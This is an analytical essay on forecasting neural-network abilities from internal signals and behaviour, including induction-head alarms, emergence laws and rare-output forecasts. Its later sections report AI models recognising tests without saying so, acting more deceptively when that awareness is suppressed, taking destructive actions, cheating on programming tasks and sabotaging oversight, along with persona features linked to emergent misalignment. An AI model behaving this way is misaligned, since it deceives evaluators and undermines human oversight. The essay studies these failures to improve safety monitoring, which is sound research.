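Howe's false-alarm results depended heavily on the language. In the original language, Howe trained ten two-layer networks on text without repetitions, which gave them no reason to learn induction, and five single-layer networks, which cannot form the usual induction circuit. None of the 15 triggered an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the two-layer networks anyway, but its score never passed 0.061. In that language, a network can predict the next token from the current one alone, so it gains nothing from attending to the previous token.

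Howe then designed a language in which the token before the current one helps to determine what comes next, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. Howe predicted that the alarm would fail, and it did. In each of ten runs where induction could not form, the head formed anyway and the alarm sounded, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe then required two signs at the same check, the previous-token head and the first slight improvement in copying. Each sign gave false alarms on its own, with the improvement in copying giving brief ones in two of ten runs. Together they gave none in the ten runs where induction was blocked. In ten runs where induction did form, the combined rule was met a median of 1,900 steps earlier, and the runs met it in exactly the order in which they later formed induction. Howe had fixed the rule before training these networks, but had discarded two earlier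 designs for the language that did not work.

The repaired alarm is no longer purely internal, because early behaviour was needed to tell what the head was for in this language. In the first language, early behaviour carried no information about timing. A network can contain the same structure that supports induction elsewhere but use it for something else. The internal-structure definition requires that the new variables produce the ability, and an alarm that only checks whether a structure exists does not test that requirement.

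### Signals that need no known mechanism

An ability is hardest to predict when nobody knows its mechanism. A label-free signal would help here, because it detects that a network is reorganising without requiring researchers to know what the network is learning. Howe looked for such a signal in 466 runs of grokking, or delayed generalisation. One probe, based on the spectrum of the network's activity, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tested it on new runs, it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an experimental change to their training, rather than which were about to generalise.

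Other signals in the grokking experiments also failed. Thresholds that Howe had fitted on modular arithmetic did not work on handwritten digits, and those fitted on digits did not work on arithmetic. For one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm kept false alarms below 5%, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than networks that were about to succeed. On the digits, an alarm that combined several measures gave 10,400 steps of warning under normal training, but none when Howe changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked generalisation. A simpler probe for the relevant content still gave thousands of steps of warning after that change, but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

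Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) also propose spectral warnings, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They apply a quantity modelled on heat capacity, which in physics often peaks when a substance changes phase, to four kinds of transition in neural networks. According to Howe, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates, calibrated intervals or comparisons with simpler signals. Their indicator may work, but Howe's probe also looked excellent until it was tested on runs in which no transition was coming. A spectral signal whose forecasts haven't been scored is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast an ability they don't understand.

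### How far to trust one study

This work is a preprint by a single author, Howe, who kept the registered plans in his own public code repository instead of an independent registry. Others can use the time stamps there to check that a plan came before its results, but no outside body vouches for them. The forecasts concern one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. The timing also varied only modestly between seeds. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, and Howe had required a ratio of at least 1.3.

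The paper calls its alarms "certified" because the properly combined signal stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs. "Certified" is a strong word for this evidence, since 33 silent runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. That limit assumes the runs are alike, but only ten came from the language designed to mislead the alarm, and ten silent runs are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

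Howe's blind tests are promising, but they are one person's results, and nobody appears to have published a replication or criticism of them yet. Barez and colleagues do not mention Howe where they discuss forecasting, and they hold that early-warning signals need prospective validation before anyone relies on them. A replication should take few resources, because Howe ran everything on a single consumer graphics card and released the code.

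### Predicting which abilities last

A forecast that an ability will appear does not predict whether the model will keep it. The smallest Pythia model that Howe examined lost much of its induction head late in training. Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied such losses in *Natural Ungrokking* and registered their predictions beforehand. They trained networks with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether these continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". In one run on web text, the network chose "she" 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500, although the training text had not changed. A general preference for "he" had displaced the rule of matching the pronoun to the name.

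The pronoun rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with many examples supporting the rule, and in none of the runs on web text. The two collections differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the text directly to test another rule, that "an" precedes a vowel. As they changed "an" to "a" in a growing share of cases, final accuracy fell step by step from 96% to zero. Adding examples of the pronoun rule did not restore it in networks trained on web text, even at three times the density found in TinyStories.

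Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and eight could not be scored because a control had failed. They were good at predicting which rules would survive, but their theory of how much evidence a rule needs misplaced the boundary. The successful forecasts, like the equation for induction heads, were based on the training data, not the network's internal structure.

Li and Sreedhar also tracked what they call a mechanism metric, the average of

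log P(she) − log P(he)

over prompts with a girl's name. In the two web runs where they could use it, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and behaviour collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. This gives almost no warning, and it could hardly have done otherwise. The network answers correctly when "she" is more probable than "he", so a margin between the two will cross zero at about the time the answers change. The sceptic's complaint fits this metric well, because it redescribes the behaviour on a finer scale. Li and Sreedhar's separate analysis of attention heads looks at the inside more directly, but they label it exploratory and made no forecasts from it.

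### What remains of the circularity charge

In Howe's runs, the previous-token head was present for hundreds of steps before the networks could copy. In the misleading language, it formed in networks that never learned to copy. The alarm rule was fixed before the test networks existed, so nobody could adjust the structure to fit the ability. If these results hold up, they rebut the objection that the structure is just another name for the ability in the case of induction in small networks.

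Howe's result does not show that induction is emergent in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, because Howe did not test for screening off. An internal sign can still be useful for predicting an ability, whether or not the ability counts as emergent. The forecasts do show that a claim about internal structure can have consequences that a claim about scores does not, contrary to what the comparison with the dormitive virtue implied.

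The answer also depends on earlier studies of models that already had the ability. Howe needed those studies to choose which head to watch and to build the blocked runs, since withholding what an ability needs requires knowing what that is. Howe concedes that most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and that the developers of the largest models have only one run and no blocked runs to compare it with. The circularity objection remains unanswered for abilities whose alarm rule nobody can yet write down.

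## What internal criteria could add to capability forecasting and safety decisions

A developer can learn a lot about what the next model will be able to do without looking inside any network. Looking inside takes researchers' time and, as the induction forecasts showed, requires knowing which structure to watch. An internal criterion is therefore useful for forecasting only if it improves on the best forecast based on behaviour.

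### What behaviour alone can predict

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use models that perform at about chance on a task to predict how much more capable a model must be before its performance on that task improves. They fine-tune the models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at an earlier stage of general training than models that are only prompted, and fine-tuning on more examples moves that point earlier still.

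Their method treats accuracy as flat until the model's general training loss L falls to a threshold E, after which it rises steadily:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues call this second equation an emergence law. They fit the constants to many fine-tuning runs, then set D to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The equation then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed at the task without fine-tuning. They fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion.

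| Benchmark | What it tests | Computing power of the first successful model, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. This margin is more generous than it sounds, because they estimate that 0.15 nats separates Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model from a version with about 325 billion parameters. They expect LLaMA 2 to begin solving APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at that larger size, but nobody can check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters. For the four benchmarks in the table, the larger models already existed, so those forecasts were tests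 on held-out models, not advance predictions.

A second kind of forecast concerns a finished model that misbehaves too rarely for a small test to catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that a given query produces a harmful output, even if no harmful output appears in a single try. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows

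−log p(n) = c × n^(−s)

where c and s are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful output one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives about one time in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and once more gives one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

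Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse cases, which involved instructions for making dangerous substances. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability that the model gives any useful instructions. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

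Newer work examines how a model solves problems as well as whether it solves them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of transcripts in which both models got the right answer, then predicts scores on harder problems from these comparisons. The average squared error was 5.27 times smaller than with a baseline that assigns every new model the average ability of its predecessors. That baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving, but the method still failed to beat it in four of ten mathematics and science tests on earlier periods. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes training a separate model to predict a reasoning model's behaviour from one example of its written reasoning, without assuming that the text faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

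### The test of added value

An internal measure can track an ability closely and still add nothing to these forecasts. Many quantities rise as training continues, so a measure may correlate with an ability only because both follow the loss. A fair test first gives a behavioural forecaster everything that is cheap to obtain, including the loss, the model's size and its scores after fine-tuning. It then adds the internal measure and checks whether forecasts improve for models that nobody used to build the forecaster. One way to score the improvement is

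gain = average of log₂(q / p)

where p is the probability that the behavioural forecast gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability after adding the internal measure. If an ability appears after the behavioural forecast gave it 50% and the combined forecast gave it 80%, the gain is 0.68 bits. If the combined forecast gave it only 30%, the gain is −0.74 bits, and the internal measure did harm.

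The experiments on factual recall and induction suggest that a gain is possible, but neither compared the internal structure with fine-tuning results, which may be the hardest baseline to beat. If a half-formed structure makes an ability easier to teach, fine-tuning results will reflect some of that effect even if no one has identified the structure. Snell and colleagues suggest that studies of a model's internals could complement their law, but did not combine the two.

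### Abilities that a model does not show

A low score can mean a model lacks an ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out. Fine-tuning often settles the practical question, but Snell and colleagues do not know why it works. It might speed up a change inside the model that further training would have produced anyway, or expose an ability the model already has. This matters for safety because a clever prompt might also bring out an existing ability, and any user can write a prompt, while far fewer can fine-tune the model.

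An internal criterion could help to distinguish whether fine-tuning created an ability or drew on a mechanism the model already had. Researchers would identify the internal variables that produce the ability after fine-tuning, look for them in the original model, and activate them there. If the original model then performed the task, most of the mechanism must have been in place already. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the intervention might have been too crude.

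Fine-tuning also requires examples of the task, which nobody has for an ability they have not thought of. Snell and colleagues add that it may work less well for agents, which carry out long tasks by combining many skills. Internal evidence could help in these cases, but only if researchers can recognise the relevant variables without examples of the task.

### Tests that a model recognises

If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, more test queries of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Forecasts of rare outputs would then be too low, because they assume that testing resembles use. Transcripts may not help either, because the forecasting method in the saturation study depends heavily on what models write down. Hiding the models' written reasoning made its error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

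Developers discuss this problem in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant signs that the model recognised tests, and says these signs did not always appear in its written reasoning. According to *Section 4a*, a third party's notes on the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, internal evidence suggested that the model suspected a test, without saying so, in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit.

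Researchers can go further by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic reportedly did this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, found that deceptive behaviour increased, and released the model anyway. An ordinary test could not have provided this evidence.

In Anthropic's cards from the first half of 2026, internal evidence mostly supports judgments about a model's conduct. The Mythos 5 card reports it in the alignment assessment, which examines whether a model acts as its developer intends. For example, the model sometimes took destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. The Claude Opus 4.6 card lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities separately from the alignment assessment, as a requirement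 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. This separation suggests that internal measures supplement behavioural tests and do not set the capability thresholds, though a list of contents cannot show how Anthropic weighed the evidence.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also objects that most of the models grading the tests came from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

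### Changes of character during fine-tuning

The most detailed evidence for a useful internal signal concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The name "emergent misalignment" does not imply either definition of emergence.

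Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 to the model's activity to see which caused misbehaviour. This left ten features. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

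The team then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already much more active, while the score on a 44-question misalignment test was still zero. Misbehaviour appeared on the test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored zero on the 44-question test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests.

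These results are promising, but they do not measure lead time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the models with 5% bad examples did not later fail the test. The rise of the feature in these models could be an early sign of misalignment that the test missed, or a false alarm. The cheating model supports the early-sign reading. Wang and colleagues also report that the feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, but they had used some of those misaligned models to select it.

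Better behavioural tests might also close the gap. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes research in which misalignment disappeared from general tests but persisted on prompts resembling the training examples. A persona feature would have to predict something that such prompts do not reveal to show added value.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features similar to GPT-4o's in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and weakening one returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

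A persona vector is a simpler tool for the same purpose. It is a model's average activity when it shows a trait minus its average activity when it does not. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers used these vectors on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict how a set of training examples would change a model's character before they trained on it. For instance, training on real conversations that scored high on the flattery vector made the model more prone to flattery than training on random conversations did.

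This comes close to the test of added value. The pattern held even after a language model had removed every example it flagged as showing the trait, so the vectors detected something the model's filtering had missed. But the experiment compared chosen extremes of the data, so it does not show how accurately someone could forecast the result of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

Researchers disagree about what these signals represent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, activity in a 235-billion-parameter model varied along fewer dimensions across roles. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses another account, without personas, in which the model follows instructions more readily and interprets their intent as hostile. A persona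 feature can be a good predictor even if it is mislabeled. But if some models become misaligned by losing the ability to tell characters apart, an alarm triggered by a rise in one feature may miss them.

### Why the largest models are harder

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy because they already knew the misbehaviour, could bring it out with a fixed set of prompts, and had a grader that could detect it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature still came in the top 100, but they needed the misalignment test to learn which of the 100 mattered.

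Howe concedes that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. Developers of frontier models also lack the repeated training runs, and the runs in which an ability is blocked from developing, that they would need to measure false alarms. Barez and colleagues describe, for a different purpose, work that suggests how to obtain blocked runs. A team removed text related to biological hazards from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which did not acquire the targeted knowledge. A proposed alarm for that knowledge should go off in models trained on the full data but not in those trained on the filtered data. Passing this test would still not show that the same threshold works in a much larger model.

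Changes in training methods can make both kinds of forecast less reliable. Forecasters who used transcripts from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which were trained in a new way. Snell and colleagues warn that their law may fail for other architectures or for models that learn from another model's outputs. For internal forecasts, a sparse autoencoder fitted before a long period of fine-tuning may no longer describe the model afterwards. An internal alarm would have an advantage if the mechanism stayed the same when the training method changed, but in small networks, thresholds fitted in one setting have already failed in another.

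Barez and colleagues judge most early-warning evidence to be retrospective, and they outline how a developer could use an early-warning signal. The developer would first set an acceptable range for a quantity and decide how to respond if it leaves that range. They would then monitor the quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if there is a breach, and test whether the intervention worked. Nobody has published a system that carries out all these steps at scale.

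### Acting on an alarm that is usually wrong

Even an accurate alarm will be wrong most of the time if the ability is rare. Suppose a developer divides training into monitoring periods, and a dangerous ability appears in 2% of them. The alarm has 90% sensitivity, so it sounds in 90% of those periods, and it also sounds in 5% of the others. In 1,000 periods, the expected counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
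|---|---|---|---|
| Ability appears | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ability does not appear | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or about 27%.

Such an alarm can still be worth acting on if the response costs much less than the harm. If responding costs c and prevents a loss of L whenever the alarm is right, the average benefit is 0.27 × L, which exceeds c when L is more than about 3.7 times c. A few days of extra testing would easily meet this condition for a dangerous ability, but abandoning an expensive training run might not.

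The alarm also reduces the amount of thorough testing needed. The developer would investigate 67 periods instead of 1,000 and still catch 18 of the 20 in which the ability appears. If a second test had the same error rates and made its errors independently, the ability would appear in about 87% of the periods that both tests flagged. Two internal measures from the same autoencoder would probably not be independent, so a behavioural test is a better second check.

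Barez and colleagues describe similar reasoning about forecasts of which passages a model will memorise. If a forecast misses a passage, developers train a full model that leaks it, whereas a false alarm only wastes a trial run that takes little compute. The forecasters therefore tried above all to avoid misses.

These calculations depend on numbers that nobody has for a frontier model. The 33 blocked runs in the induction study were compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and at that rate only 17% of the alarms in this example would be right. If the ability appeared in 0.2% of periods instead of 2%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, about 3% of alarms would be right. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because a model might acquire the ability through a mechanism that the alarm does not monitor. The 0.2% chance of a missed ability after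 no alarm assumes that the alarm has 90% sensitivity.

### The forecast and the word "emergent"

A developer can do this arithmetic without deciding whether the ability is emergent. They need to know how likely the ability is, how soon it might appear and what a response would cost. On this view, the internal-structure definition is irrelevant to safety decisions, and arguing about it could delay them.

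The persona features support this view. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona with an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activity on ordinary pretraining text. They think the model learned such personas before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning strengthened them. If so, the structure was not new, so the misbehaviour would not count as emergent under the definition of Krakauer and colleagues. A developer would still want to know that the feature had become more active.

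Defenders of the definition can reply that it helps researchers decide what to measure. It requires variables that produce the ability, so researchers using it would have had reason to expect the false alarms from the previous-token head. The screening-off requirement is also useful, because an alarm based only on the monitored variables will miss some cases if other details still affect the behaviour.

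Lee and colleagues add a benefit that forecasting scores cannot provide. Two models can score the same while one uses a sound method and the other a brittle shortcut. Researchers who know which mechanism a model uses can predict where it should fail and test those inputs before release. This benefit comes from knowing the mechanism, whether or not it is new. A monitoring team that applied the definition strictly and watched only for structures formed during fine-tuning would have missed the toxic persona, because it already existed.
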